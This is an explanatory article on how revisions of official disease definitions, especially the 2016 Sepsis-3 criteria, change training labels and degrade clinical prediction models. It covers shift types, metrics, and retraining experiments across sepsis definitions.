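# Clinical AI when the definition of a disease is officially revised

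## How an official definition becomes a training label

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that estimates the risk that a patient has a particular disease or will soon develop it. It bases the estimate on what a hospital or clinic has recorded about the patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier diagnoses. Developers usually build these models by machine learning. They gather the records of many past patients, give each record a label that marks whether the patient had the disease, and adjust the program until its estimates fit the labels as closely as they can.

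For a few outcomes, such as death in hospital, the label is close to a plain fact. The review *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* notes that the definition of a death in hospital is typically the same from one hospital to the next, even though death rates differ. For most diseases, somebody has to decide where the line falls, such as how high a blood pressure counts as high or how many symptoms make a psychiatric disorder. The official bodies that set these definitions revise them from time to time, and a model trained on labels from before a revision keeps predicting the disease under the old definition. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) calls such models "time-locked".

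### From concept to label

Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, illustrates the whole chain well because no single test determines who has it. The chain starts with a disease concept stated in words. Under Sepsis-3, the international definition of 2016, sepsis is "life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a dysregulated host response to infection", as quoted in *The global burden of sepsis*. No laboratory test measures whether a response is dysregulated, so the experts behind Sepsis-3 also proposed measurable criteria. A patient counts as having sepsis if they have a suspected or confirmed infection and their Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score rises by two points or more. The score ranges from 0 to 24 and covers six organ systems.

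Even this rule can't be applied directly to a database, since hospital records have no reliable field for "suspected infection", so a programmer has to choose a proxy. Cohen, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle variation in sepsis-III definitions markedly influences predictive performance*, used a blood culture together with a course of antibiotics as the sign that doctors suspected infection. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours, and if the culture came first, the antibiotic had to follow within 72 hours. They also required at least two antibiotic doses within 96 hours. None of these numbers appears in the wording of the definition, but each affects which patients are labeled positive.

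The code that applies the definition outputs the label, sometimes with a time of onset, and developers fit the model to this output. If Z is the set of measurements the rule needs and g_v is the rule in version v of the definition, the label is Y = g_v(Z). A version includes both the published criteria and the code that applies them, because either can change without the other.

The model's inputs, X, are a different set of data, although they often overlap with Z. A model meant to warn doctors six hours ahead can use only the data recorded by noon if it runs at noon, while the labelling code can also use data from that evening. Too much overlap is a problem because, according to *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions*, a model given the same measurements that make up the criteria produces circular predictions and finds no new relationships in the data.

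Cohen and colleagues also showed how much the code step can matter even when the definition has not been revised. The Sepsis-3 text does not specify when sepsis begins, so researchers have variously used the time of organ failure, the time of suspected infection, or whichever came earlier. In one database of intensive care patients in Boston, the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178 depending on which time was used. The range is so wide partly because the team excluded patients whose sepsis began within four hours of entering intensive care, and changing the onset time changed which patients were excluded.

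Many developers save work by taking their labels from the diagnosis codes that hospitals already enter, which come from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), maintained by the World Health Organization (WHO). But sepsis can be translated into these codes in very different ways. *Multinational trends in sepsis mortality between 1985 and 2019* describes one common translation that relies on 105 infection codes in the ninth revision and 150 in the tenth, and another that uses six and nine. *Discharge diagnoses versus medical record review in the identification of community-acquired sepsis* compared codes with a full reading of the charts for 379 hospital stays with serious infection. The charts showed 122 cases of severe sepsis, of which the codes identified 52, so a model trained on such labels partly learns which patients get coded.

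In psychiatry, g_v is often a clinician's judgement, and much of Z is a conversation that nobody recorded in full. Nobody can rerun that rule on an old record, which matters when the criteria change.

### Who revises definitions, and why

Specialist societies write the criteria for many physical diseases, usually through an expert panel that publishes them in a statement or treatment guideline. The American Psychiatric Association does the same for mental disorders in its *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual* (DSM). The World Health Organization (WHO) revises the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). Government agencies have their own rules for purposes such as hospital quality reporting. Kawtharany, Azzam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proposed framework for unifying disease definitions in guideline development* that these parties may define the same disease differently, so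 a developer can face several definitions in force at once.

A DSM revision starts when outsiders submit a proposal with evidence. A steering committee reviews it, the public comments, and the American Psychiatric Association's Board of Trustees makes the final decision. One recent proposal, open for comment until April 30, 2026, would clarify how clinicians grade the severity of autism. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposed a larger change in January, a new model for the manual. WBHM (2026) reported that the next edition will be an online "living document" that is easier to update, with no strict timeline. If that plan holds, developers of psychiatric models should expect smaller, more frequent revisions.

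*Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) gives the fullest count of the reasons panels offer for changing definitions. It covers the most recent decisions by panels on 14 common conditions in the United States, 16 publications in all, and records what each panel changed and the reason it gave. Some panels cited new evidence that people once considered normal were at risk of later illness, which was the argument for "pre-hypertension" in 2003. The panel on Alzheimer's disease pointed to new biomarkers, and the one on rheumatoid arthritis wanted earlier treatment and more consistent research. Other panels wanted simpler rules.

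Fairness is another reason to revise a definition. The American Psychiatric Association says the current DSM text went through a review of how racism and discrimination affect diagnosis, and kidney specialists had a similar aim when they removed race from the standard equation for kidney function in 2021.

Some researchers distrust how panels revise disease definitions. Moynihan and colleagues found that on average 75% of panel members disclosed ties to industry, and that no publication included a rigorous assessment of the harm a wider definition might do. They chose conditions from the costliest diseases and the best-selling drugs, so their findings probably overstate commercial influence on the average revision. Concern about the process still led Doust, Vandvik and colleagues (2017) to draw up an eight-item checklist for panels in *Guidance for modifying the definition of diseases*. The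 checklist includes what triggered the change and the number of people it would affect, which is the first thing a model's developer needs to know.

What counts as a disease can change without a committee's decision. *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* lists changes in tests and drift in doctors' unspoken thresholds for diagnosis alongside formal revisions, which at least leave a dated document.

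### Widening, narrowing and reshaping

A revision can widen a disease category by adding people without removing any, narrow it by removing people without adding any, or reshape it by doing both. Of the 16 publications Moynihan and colleagues examined, ten widened a definition, one narrowed it (anemia in chronic kidney disease), and five had an unclear effect. The unclear cases include type 2 diabetes, for which an expert committee proposed a different blood test with new cut-points in 2009. Changing the test can easily reshape a category, since two tests seldom identify exactly the same people.

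Discordant patients are those who have the disease under one version of the definition but not the other. If the new version adds a share A of all patients and drops a share D, the discordant share is A + D, while prevalence changes by A − D. A revision that adds 5% of patients and drops another 5% changes the label of one patient in ten but leaves prevalence the same, so you can't detect these changes from prevalence alone.

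### What kind of shift a revision is

Statisticians classify differences between training data and later data by which part of the distribution changes. In covariate shift, the distribution of patient data, P(X), changes but the relation between data and label stays the same, as when a model built on younger adults is applied to older ones. In prevalence shift, the share of patients who carry the label, P(Y), changes. In concept shift, the relation between data and label, P(Y|X), changes, so a patient with the same data has a different chance of carrying the label.

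When a new definition is applied to the same patients, P(X) stays the same, but P(Y|X) changes for people who resemble the discordant patients, those whom the old and new definitions classify differently. A revision is therefore a concept shift. P(Y) usually changes too, which is easy to mistake for prevalence shift. In the textbook form of prevalence shift, more people fall ill but the ill look as they did before, and a developer can often repair the model by adjusting for the new rate. After a revision, the newly included patients may look quite different from the old ones, in which case adjusting for the overall rate will not enable the model to identify them.

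A change in a disease's definition can be classified as more than one kind of drift. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) reports the consensus of a working group at the UK's medicines regulator. It lists revised diagnostic criteria and the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10 under concept drift, but lists hospitals' differing sepsis definitions under "target drift", its term for prevalence shift. Either classification is defensible, because changing a definition alters both the prevalence of the label and its relationship to the inputs. Coding changes can also affect the inputs themselves. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) notes that covariate and concept shift often occur together, since new coding standards can change both the model's inputs and the outcome it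 has to predict.

Butler and colleagues sort data shifts into three groups by source. Population-level shifts are changes in the patients, such as a move from hospital cases to the milder ones a family doctor sees. The second group covers changes in how institutions select, treat and measure people, such as when a model built on measured body mass index later receives patients' own estimates. Definition-level shifts are changes in what the recorded data or labels mean. For these, they cite the change from the earlier, inflammation-based sepsis criteria to Sepsis-3. They also cite COVID-19, which had no ICD-10 code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

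Butler and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the groups are not sharp. They put more sensitive diagnostic tools, which can move patients from one disease stage to another without any change in their health, in the second group, while *Potential consequences of changing disease classifications* treats a change of tests as a way of changing a disease's definition. The grouping is still useful because the right remedy depends on the source of the shift. In Butler and colleagues' fictional opening example, a sepsis model fails at a second hospital. Investigators reweight the data to match the new patients, but this doesn't help because the problem comes from differences in the hospitals' monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

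The investigators often could not have seen this in the data. P(Y|X) can change because the disease process changed, because some unrecorded cause became more common, or because the hospital began admitting different people, and these changes can all look the same statistically. Rotalinti and colleagues similarly point out that a drop in accuracy is compatible with every type of drift.

Ianatchkova (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework for Annotation Shift in Cross-Domain Machine Learning*, separates the patient's true state from the label assigned to it. A change in labelling practice is a change in P(Y_label | Y_true), which can't be measured directly because nobody observes the true state. If a new scanner makes the same arthritis look worse, the relation between image and grade will shift even though every radiologist grades as before. In tests on synthetic data and on X-rays of arthritic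 joints, Ianatchkova found that changed labelling produced lopsided errors when a model from one setting graded cases from the other. Such errors make changed labelling a plausible explanation but do not prove it.

An official revision is easier to handle than these cases, provided that the hospital stored Z. A developer can apply the old and new rules to the same records. Any disagreement must come from the rules, because everything else is identical, so the developer doesn't need to know the patients' true state to explain it. The comparison is harder to interpret on records made after the revision, because doctors may have begun to order different tests in response to the new criteria.

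### What a revision does to a model that stays the same

Assessing the damage to a model's performance requires several measures. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) reviews 32, but only a few are needed here. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the label whom the model flags. Precision is the share of flagged patients who have the label. Accuracy is the share of all patients for whom the model's yes or no is correct.

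Two other measures apply to the risk score itself and don't depend on a cut-off for flagging patients. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the label above a random patient without it, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the label.

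An invented example shows how these measures differ. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have the disease under the old rule. The new rule drops 40 of them and adds 90 others, for a total of 250. The model does not change, so it flags the same 180 patients before and after the revision.

| Invented patients | Number | Flagged by the model | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept by the new rule | 160 | 140 | yes | yes |
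| Dropped | 40 | 20 | yes | no |
| Added | 90 | 10 | no | yes |
| Never included | 710 | 10 | no | no |

Under the old rule, the model flags 160 of the 200 patients who have the disease, a sensitivity of 80%. Under the new rule, it flags 150 of 250, or 60%. Precision falls from 89% (160 of 180 flagged patients) to 83% (150 of 180), and accuracy falls from 94% to 87%. Calibration also worsens. If the predicted risks average 20%, they matched the old prevalence but are now five percentage points too low on average.

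Accuracy fell by seven points although 13% of the patients changed label. It could not have fallen by more than 13 points, because the revision affects whether the model's answer is correct only for patients whose label changes. For each of those patients, the answer is right under exactly one of the two rules. If d is the share of patients whose label changes, and a is the fraction of them for whom the model's answer matched the old label, accuracy changes by d(1 − 2a). In the example, the model's answer matched the old label for 100 of the 130 patients (the 20 dropped patients it flagged and the 80 added patients it did not), so accuracy changed by 0.13 × (1 − 200/130) = −0.07.

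This is a special case of a theorem that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010. As *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) restates it, the error on new data is at most the sum of the error on old data, a term for the difference between the two sets of inputs, and a term for the disagreement between the two labelling rules. When the old and new data contain the same patients, the term for the difference in inputs is zero.

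The bound should not reassure a hospital, because it averages over everyone, and the people for whom the panel rewrote the definition may be few. In the example, the model finds 10 of the 90 added patients, a sensitivity of 11%, compared with 88% among the patients whom both rules include. Had the revision added only nine people and the model missed all nine, accuracy would have fallen by less than one percentage point.

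Precision can also be misleading. When a revision only widens a category, a fixed model's precision cannot fall, because every correct flag stays correct and some false alarms become correct. The monitoring report may show higher precision in the same month that the model begins to miss a new group of patients.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence in real data. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, they ran one unchanged model on 198,494 hospital encounters in Massachusetts and scored it against three definitions in current use: Sepsis-3, which they had used to train it; SEP-1, a federal rule for hospital quality reporting; and the Adult Sepsis Event, a federal rule for public health surveillance. The table gives precision as an average over all possible cut-offs.

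| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Average precision | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 (2.9%) | 0.89 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 (1.2%) | 0.94 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 (2.0%) | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The model ranked patients best for SEP-1, a target it had never been trained on, but its precision was a third lower for SEP-1 than for Sepsis-3. This is partly because SEP-1 cases are rarer, and precision tends to fall when there are fewer true cases to find. The difference would barely have shown up in accuracy. Even if no patient met both definitions, only 4.1% of patients would be labeled differently, so the accuracy of a yes/no alert could differ by at most 4.1 percentage points between the two. An alert that never fired would also be 97% accurate for Sepsis-3.

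The higher AUROC for SEP-1 does not mean that the definition or the model is better. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* suggests that a more inclusive definition may bring in milder cases, which are harder to tell from patients without sepsis. That is consistent with the gap between Sepsis-3 and SEP-1, but not with the result for the Adult Sepsis Event, which falls between them in number of cases and has the lowest AUROC. The review *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence for Sepsis Prediction in Emergency Departments* treats sepsis definitions as different prediction targets, and this evidence supports that approach.

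Scores from different versions of a definition are also a poor basis for choosing between models. In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, the best of three models reached an AUROC of 0.829 under the hardest reading of Sepsis-3, while the worst reached 0.844 under the easiest. A reader who compared those two figures would pick the wrong model. Much of the gap between readings came from which early-onset patients each one excluded. When the team applied the strictest exclusions to every reading, the worst model's score fell from 0.844 to 0.795.

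## Sepsis-3 and an experiment in retraining across two definitions

Intensive care specialists have defined sepsis three times, in 1991, 2001 and 2016. The 2016 revision changed the definition the most, and one team of developers has simulated its effect on a prediction model and on attempts to retrain that model. Their results are easier to judge if you know which patients each set of criteria includes.

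### From inflammation to organ failure

The 1991 conference saw sepsis as the body's inflammatory reaction to an infection. Its members called the reaction the systemic inflammatory response syndrome (SIRS), and a patient with an infection had sepsis if at least two of its four signs were present. Singer, Deutschman and colleagues (2016), in *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)*, list the signs:

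- a temperature above 38°C or below 36°C
- a heart rate above 90 beats per minute
- more than 20 breaths per minute, or a low pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood
- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

A second conference in 2001 lengthened the list of possible signs. According to *Biomarkers for Point-of-Care Diagnosis of Sepsis*, the conference did not significantly change the definitions, so Sepsis-1 and Sepsis-2 describe nearly the same patients.

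In January 2014 two intensive care societies, one European and one American, convened the 19 specialists who wrote Sepsis-3. The new definition is based on organ dysfunction instead of inflammation, and it replaces the SIRS signs with a rise of at least two points in the SOFA score. SOFA gives zero to four points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. A platelet count below 100,000 is worth two points by itself, and so is a creatinine level (a measure of kidney function) of 2.0 milligrams per decilitre. The starting score is assumed to be zero unless the patient is known to have had organ trouble before the infection.

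| | Sepsis-1 and Sepsis-2 | Sepsis-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Disease concept | Inflammatory response to infection | Life-threatening organ dysfunction from a dysregulated response to infection |
| Criteria for sepsis | Infection and at least two SIRS signs | Suspected or confirmed infection and a SOFA rise of at least two points |
| Name for sepsis with organ dysfunction | Severe sepsis | Sepsis |
| Septic shock | Low blood pressure that persists despite fluids | Need for drugs to hold up blood pressure, and blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, despite fluids |

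The specialists also proposed the version numbers, copying the practice of software developers, to emphasize that more versions would follow.

### Who leaves and who enters

Two invented patients show how the definitions differ. A woman of 30 has a kidney infection, a temperature of 38.9°C and a pulse of 110, but all her organs work normally. She has sepsis under the old criteria but only an infection under Sepsis-3. A man of 80 has pneumonia with a normal temperature, pulse, breathing rate and white cell count, but his creatinine has risen from normal to 2.3. He meets only the Sepsis-3 definition. Patients like him are fairly common. Singer and colleagues cite data from intensive care units in Australia and New Zealand, where one in eight patients with an infection and new organ failure had fewer than two SIRS signs.

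Sepsis-3 also changed what the word "sepsis" means. Under the old terms, a patient with infection, SIRS and a failing organ had "severe sepsis". The task force dropped that term because all sepsis now counts as severe, as *Getting a consensus* (Machado, Assunção and colleagues, 2016) explains. Singer and colleagues match the new "sepsis" to the old "severe sepsis" in their table of terms and diagnosis codes. A developer who joins older and newer databases on a column headed "sepsis" may therefore be treating two different diseases as one.

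The best figures on the overlap come from *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis* (2016), the study that supplied the task force with its evidence. Seymour, Liu and colleagues searched 1.3 million hospital encounters in Pennsylvania, found 148,907 with suspected infection, and used half of these to compare the candidate criteria. Among the 7,932 intensive care patients in that half, 84% had at least two SIRS signs and 91% had at least two SOFA points. The share who met only one of these two criteria is therefore between 7% and 25%. It would be 7% if everyone with at least two SIRS signs also had at least two SOFA points, and 25% if the two groups overlapped as little as those totals allow.

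Outside intensive care, about 36% of infected patients met the SIRS rule and about 34% met the SOFA rule, so switching definitions would have barely changed case counts on the wards. I calculated these figures from the percentages of survivors and of patients who died that met each rule, which Seymour and colleagues report. But the two scores agreed poorly. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, SIRS and SOFA reached 0.43 in intensive care, while SOFA and another organ failure score reached 0.87. Agreement between scores was generally lower outside intensive care.

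### Objections to the new criteria

The task force objected that many hospital patients show two of the SIRS signs without ever having an infection, and that in an infected patient, a fever and a fast pulse may be a healthy response. It also objected that SIRS predicted death less well than SOFA. Among infected patients in intensive care, SIRS had an AUROC of 0.64 for death in hospital, compared with 0.74 for SOFA.

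However, predicting death is a questionable test of a diagnosis. Infected patients die of many causes, and a score can identify frail patients without identifying those who have sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that the Sepsis-3 developers optimized the criteria for prognosis among patients with suspected infection, not to identify true cases definitively. The task force conceded most of this. It wrote that no criteria can be validated unambiguously because sepsis has no definitive test, so it checked several kinds of indirect evidence. That is a fair reply, but the evidence for SOFA was much weaker outside intensive care, where its AUROC was 0.79 against 0.76 for SIRS.

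Another worry is that doctors who wait for organs to fail before they call an illness sepsis may treat it late. Singer and colleagues answer that a low score should never postpone treatment of an infection, and that SIRS signs can still help doctors recognize one. The Pennsylvania data suggest that the old rule was no safer in this respect. Outside intensive care, 64% of the infected patients who died had at least two SIRS signs around the time doctors suspected infection, and 68% had at least two SOFA points, so either rule would have missed about a third of them.

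The most important objection for training labels is that SOFA needs blood tests that many patients never have, while three of the four SIRS signs can be checked at the bedside. Outside intensive care, 62% of encounters in the Pennsylvania records had no bilirubin result, which SOFA uses to assess the liver, and 74% had no blood oxygen ratio. Seymour and colleagues counted missing values as normal, which is standard practice for such scores. A patient can therefore get a negative Sepsis-3 label because nobody ordered the test, and a model trained on such labels will partly predict which patients doctors chose to investigate. The task force replied that the tests are often part of routine care. It also offered a quick bedside score that needs no laboratory tests, but only as a prompt to look further.

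The task force also admitted that experts had chosen SOFA's cut-offs by consensus, and it asked for an updated score, which came out as SOFA-2 in October 2025. The SIRS criteria are still used in the United States, including in the federal quality rule SEP-1, so a hospital there can use a Sepsis-3 model on its wards and a SIRS-based rule in its quality reports.

### A simulated revision at four hospitals

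Rahmani, Thapa and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning*, tested what happens to a model when the definition of sepsis changes. They used 112,972 encounters from four hospitals, dated January 2018 to January 2022. Doctors had known of Sepsis-3 for years by then, so the team simulated the revision. They labeled the 74,426 encounters before January 1, 2021 according to Sepsis-1 and the 38,546 later ones according to Sepsis-3.

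The models had to predict sepsis 24 hours ahead from the previous 48 hours of data. The inputs were age, sex and 23 vital signs and laboratory results, including measurements for all four SIRS signs and for several parts of SOFA. An alert that came after the onset of sepsis counted as a miss. The team excluded anyone who had sepsis within a day of admission.

The researchers built two kinds of model because developers retrain them differently. One was XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. At each step, they rebuilt it from scratch on all the old and new data. The other was a recurrent neural network, which processes measurements in time order. They froze its early layers and adjusted the later ones using only the newest data.

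The later encounters arrived in batches of 4,000. At each step, the team retrained the model on the latest batch and tested it on the next one. They compared each retrained model with a baseline trained on the Sepsis-1 records and never updated. All test labels followed Sepsis-3.

At most of the eight steps, the retrained XGBoost model ranked patients less accurately than the unchanged baseline, and it caught up only toward the end. Dropping the oldest encounters as new ones came in did not help. The team then relabelled the old records under Sepsis-3 and retrained on the whole set. This model ended with an AUROC of 0.877, against 0.852 for the baseline. The journal version, *Assessing the effects of data drift on the performance of machine learning* (2023), gives the same figures.

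Rahmani and colleagues concluded that a new definition may require a full overhaul of the model, and that adding new labels to old ones may not work. Their evidence supports the warning about mixed labels better than it supports the benefit of relabelling.

### Where the improvement came from

The fully relabelled model had new labels and up to 32,000 more recent encounters to learn from. Either difference from the baseline could explain its higher score.

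A companion run in the same paper helps to separate them. It used Sepsis-3 labels throughout, with the same split date and batches, to see how a model's performance changed over time when the definition stayed the same. The table compares the XGBoost results from the last step of both runs, all scored on Sepsis-3 labels.

| Labels on the records before 2021 | Records used for training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
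| Sepsis-1 | Before 2021 only | 0.852 |
| Sepsis-3 | Before 2021 only | 0.853 |
| Sepsis-3 (companion run) | Before 2021 and later batches | 0.874 |
| Sepsis-3 (full relabelling) | Before 2021 and later batches | 0.877 |

With the training period held fixed, switching from the old labels to the new ones raised AUROC by 0.001. In the companion run, where no label changed, adding the recent data raised it by 0.021. So at that point the old definition seems to have barely hurt the model's ranking of patients, and most of the 0.025 improvement came from adding the more recent data. According to the published description, the models in the two bottom rows should have had the same labels and training records, but their scores differ by 0.003, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

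This is an inference from separately reported figures, and Rahmani and colleagues do not draw it themselves. It covers only the last step. The two baselines also had slightly different training data, because the exclusion rules depend on when sepsis begins. The Sepsis-1 baseline had 224,084 training samples and the Sepsis-3 baseline had 202,880, and the extra 10% may have offset some of the harm from outdated labels.

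Another simulation in the paper supports the same conclusion. The team trained a model on Sepsis-3 labels from before July 2020 and tested it through the pandemic. Its final score was 0.811, compared with 0.853 for a model whose training data ran six months longer and whose test patients came from roughly the same months. The first model also trained on a third fewer encounters, so recency can't explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is about 40 times the one between the two definitions.

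The effect may have been small partly because the experiment left out everyone who had sepsis in the first 24 hours, which removes a large part of the disease. In Seymour and colleagues' hospitals, when doctors suspected an infection, they did so within about 19 hours of arrival in three-quarters of cases. If the experiment's four hospitals were similar, it mostly tested sepsis that develops later in a hospital stay and provides little evidence about the feverish emergency department patients whom the revision was most likely to reclassify.

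### Calibration and alerts

A revision can also worsen a model's calibration, which AUROC does not measure. Rahmani and colleagues measured calibration as the number of observed cases divided by the number the model predicted, where 1 is ideal. The fully relabelled model was clearly better calibrated than the old baseline. But retraining also generally improved calibration in the companion run, so newer data probably explains part of the gain.

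The ratio can also miss errors that cancel out. Suppose a model predicts 50 cases among patients the new definition drops and none among patients it adds, but all 50 actual cases are among the added patients. The ratio is a perfect 1, although the model is wrong about both groups. The team acknowledges that average calibration is a weak test and suggests stronger ones for future work.

They also reported lift, which is precision divided by prevalence. If 5% of all patients have sepsis and 15% of flagged patients do, lift is 3. The team measured it at the cut-off where each model caught 80% of cases, and at a fixed sensitivity it has a simple meaning:

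lift = 0.8 / (share of patients flagged)

A lift of 3.2 means the hospital has to flag a quarter of its patients to catch 80% of the cases. The team described the lift curves of the relabelled model and the old baseline as "not very distinctive", so nurses would have seen about as many alerts from either model for the same number of cases caught.

That result somewhat overstates the old model's performance, because the comparison sets each model's cut-off to produce 80% sensitivity. A hospital that kept its old cut-off after a revision might catch 80% of cases under Sepsis-1 but a different share under Sepsis-3, and it would find out only by relabelling some recent records and checking the model against them.

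### Why mixed labels can make a model worse

If the old labels did so little damage by themselves, it is odd that adding correct new ones made the XGBoost model worse. In an ideal case it can't happen. Let p_old(x) be the chance that a patient with data x has the disease under the old definition, and p_new(x) the chance under the new one. If a share w of the training records carries new labels and the patients themselves have not changed, a model with unlimited data will estimate

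p_mix(x) = (1 − w) p_old(x) + w p_new(x)

For any two patients, if both definitions put the same one at higher risk, the mixture does too. If the definitions disagree, its ranking matches one or the other. So, judged by the new definition, the mixture correctly ranks every pair that the old model did, and its AUROC on the new labels can't be lower than the old model's.

Real training sets violate both assumptions. Data are limited, so contradictory labels on similar patients act as noise. The mix of patients also changes over time, so the share of new labels differs between kinds of patient. An invented example shows how much harm these unequal shares can do. Suppose the old rule labels 30% of type A patients and 20% of type B, and a stricter new rule labels 15% and 10%. Type A patients have the higher risk under both rules. But they are mostly recent arrivals, so 90% of their records carry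 new labels, compared with 10% of type B records.

| | Old rule | New rule | Share of records with new labels | Risk learned from mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 30% | 15% | 90% | 16.5% |
| Type B | 20% | 10% | 10% | 19.0% |

The retrained model ranks type B above type A, which is wrong under both definitions. The original model ranked them correctly. In effect, the retrained model uses patients' characteristics as a proxy for whether their records date from before or after the revision, and this difference in timing affects its ranking as if it were a difference in health.

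Something like this could well have happened at the four hospitals. Only patients admitted from January 2021 onward, during the pandemic, had the new labels, and sepsis was substantially more common in that period even in the companion run, which held the definition fixed. Rahmani and colleagues blame the mixing of labels but did not test the mechanism, so limited data remains an equally good explanation.

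The share of new labels in the training data fits the slow recovery under either explanation. Only about 5% of the encounters available for training had new labels after the first batch, and about 30% did after the eighth. Even if the team dropped old records to keep the training set at its original size, more than half of it would still have had Sepsis-1 labels at the end.

The neural network's results add little to the case against mixed labels. Retraining it across the change of definition produced a similar pattern, but retraining also lowered its AUROC in the companion run, where every label followed Sepsis-3. The team says its method of updating the network was poor to begin with, so the losses can't be attributed to the labels. The evidence against mixed labels therefore comes from one kind of model in one simulation.

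### How far the simulation resembles a real revision

The Sepsis-3 labels were incomplete because the hospitals' data did not include the Glasgow Coma Scale, the bedside measure of consciousness that SOFA uses to assess the brain. Moderate confusion alone can add two SOFA points, enough to meet the Sepsis-3 threshold, but an infected patient whose only failing organ was the brain got a negative label. The labels therefore missed some of the patients Sepsis-3 was meant to add, which probably made the two definitions look more alike than they are.

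The experiment also switched definitions suddenly and changed only the labels. In a real revision, some doctors adopt the new criteria years before others, and they may order different tests once the criteria call for them. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce a gradual change, but argue that sepsis definitions change in discrete steps. This is true of the published criteria but less true of labels based on doctors' diagnoses, which change only as doctors adopt the new criteria.

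All the authors were employees or contractors of Dascena, a company whose hospital network supplied the data, and one held stock options. They concluded that sepsis models will probably need less infrastructure for monitoring and retraining than models in fields where data drift is more continuous. A company that works on such models would welcome that conclusion. Nobody outside Dascena appears to have repeated the simulation.

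### Other tests across definitions

Dutta and colleagues' study in Massachusetts comes closest, though in the opposite direction. It tested a model trained on Sepsis-3 against an older style of criteria, a version of SEP-1 that requires two SIRS signs and organ dysfunction. The model ranked patients better on SEP-1 than on Sepsis-3 and gave slightly more warning, a median of 4.5 hours before onset under SEP-1 compared with 3.4 under Sepsis-3.

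This agrees with the small drop in ranking performance in Rahmani and colleagues' figures. But SEP-1 resembles the old severe sepsis more than the old sepsis. Patients with a fever, a fast pulse and healthy organs, the main group that Sepsis-3 removed, count as negative under both SEP-1 and Sepsis-3, so the Massachusetts study can't show how a model handles them.

*A comparative analysis of sepsis digital phenotyping methods* (2021) compared Sepsis-3 labels with several sets of labels based on diagnosis codes in more than 22,000 intensive care patients. The code-based labels mostly agreed with one another but disagreed considerably with Sepsis-3. Two of three algorithms performed better when built on Sepsis-3 than on the other labels. The comparison addresses which label is easier to predict, but not how a model built on one label performs when the hospital adopts another.

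### Three readings of one definition

Even a developer who relabels every record with Sepsis-3 still has to choose among the three possible start times that Cohen and colleagues compared. They coded them as follows:

- **Organ failure time:** the first moment at which the SOFA score stands two points above its initial value.
- **Suspicion time:** the blood culture or the first antibiotic dose, whichever came first.
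- **Earliest time:** whichever of the other two times came first.

In the standard analysis, the rise in SOFA had to occur between 24 hours before the suspicion time and 12 hours after it. The team also tried other windows, and the number of admissions with sepsis ranged from 867 to 2,178, depending on the window and the start time.

The team excluded patients whose sepsis began in their first four hours, so the choice of start time also affected which patients stayed in the study. For example, a patient might enter intensive care at midnight. Her SOFA score rises by two points at 2 a.m., and a doctor takes a blood culture at 9 a.m. and starts antibiotics soon after. By organ failure time or earliest time, her sepsis began at 2 a.m., so the study excludes her. By suspicion time, it began at 9 a.m., so she stays in. Her sepsis is then easy to predict, because a model has seven hours of data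 from after her organs began to fail. This probably helps to explain why every model scored highest on suspicion time.

The team trained three models on each reading to predict sepsis six hours ahead: boosted decision trees, a neural network for time series, and a Cox model, a standard statistical method for the timing of events. In the table, the first figure in each cell is the AUROC with each reading's own exclusions. The second is the AUROC with the strictest exclusions, those of the earliest time, applied to all three readings.

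| Start of sepsis | Boosted trees | Neural network | Cox model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organ failure time | 0.832 / 0.832 | 0.805 / 0.796 | 0.799 / 0.785 |
| Suspicion time | 0.869 / 0.851 | 0.856 / 0.805 | 0.844 / 0.795 |
| Earliest time | 0.829 / 0.829 | 0.793 / 0.793 | 0.780 / 0.780 |

Cohen and colleagues emphasize the first figures, in which the reading of the definition changed a given model's AUROC by up to 0.06, while the choice of model changed AUROC by 0.01 to 0.05 for a given reading. In the second figures, with the same exclusions, the choice of model has the larger effect, changing AUROC by about 0.05, compared with only 0.01 to 0.02 for the reading.

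The larger effect matters to developers even if the exclusions produce it, because any real project has to choose a start time and exclude some patients. A paper that reports its definition only as "Sepsis-3" therefore omits information that can change its score by several points. Cohen and colleagues recommend that researchers publish full details of how they extracted the label, typically with the code.

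They trained and tested each model on the same reading, so the results show how hard each version of the task is. The results do not show how a model trained on one reading would perform under another, which is what Rahmani and colleagues simulated. The 6 points in Boston and the 0.001 at the four hospitals therefore measure different things.

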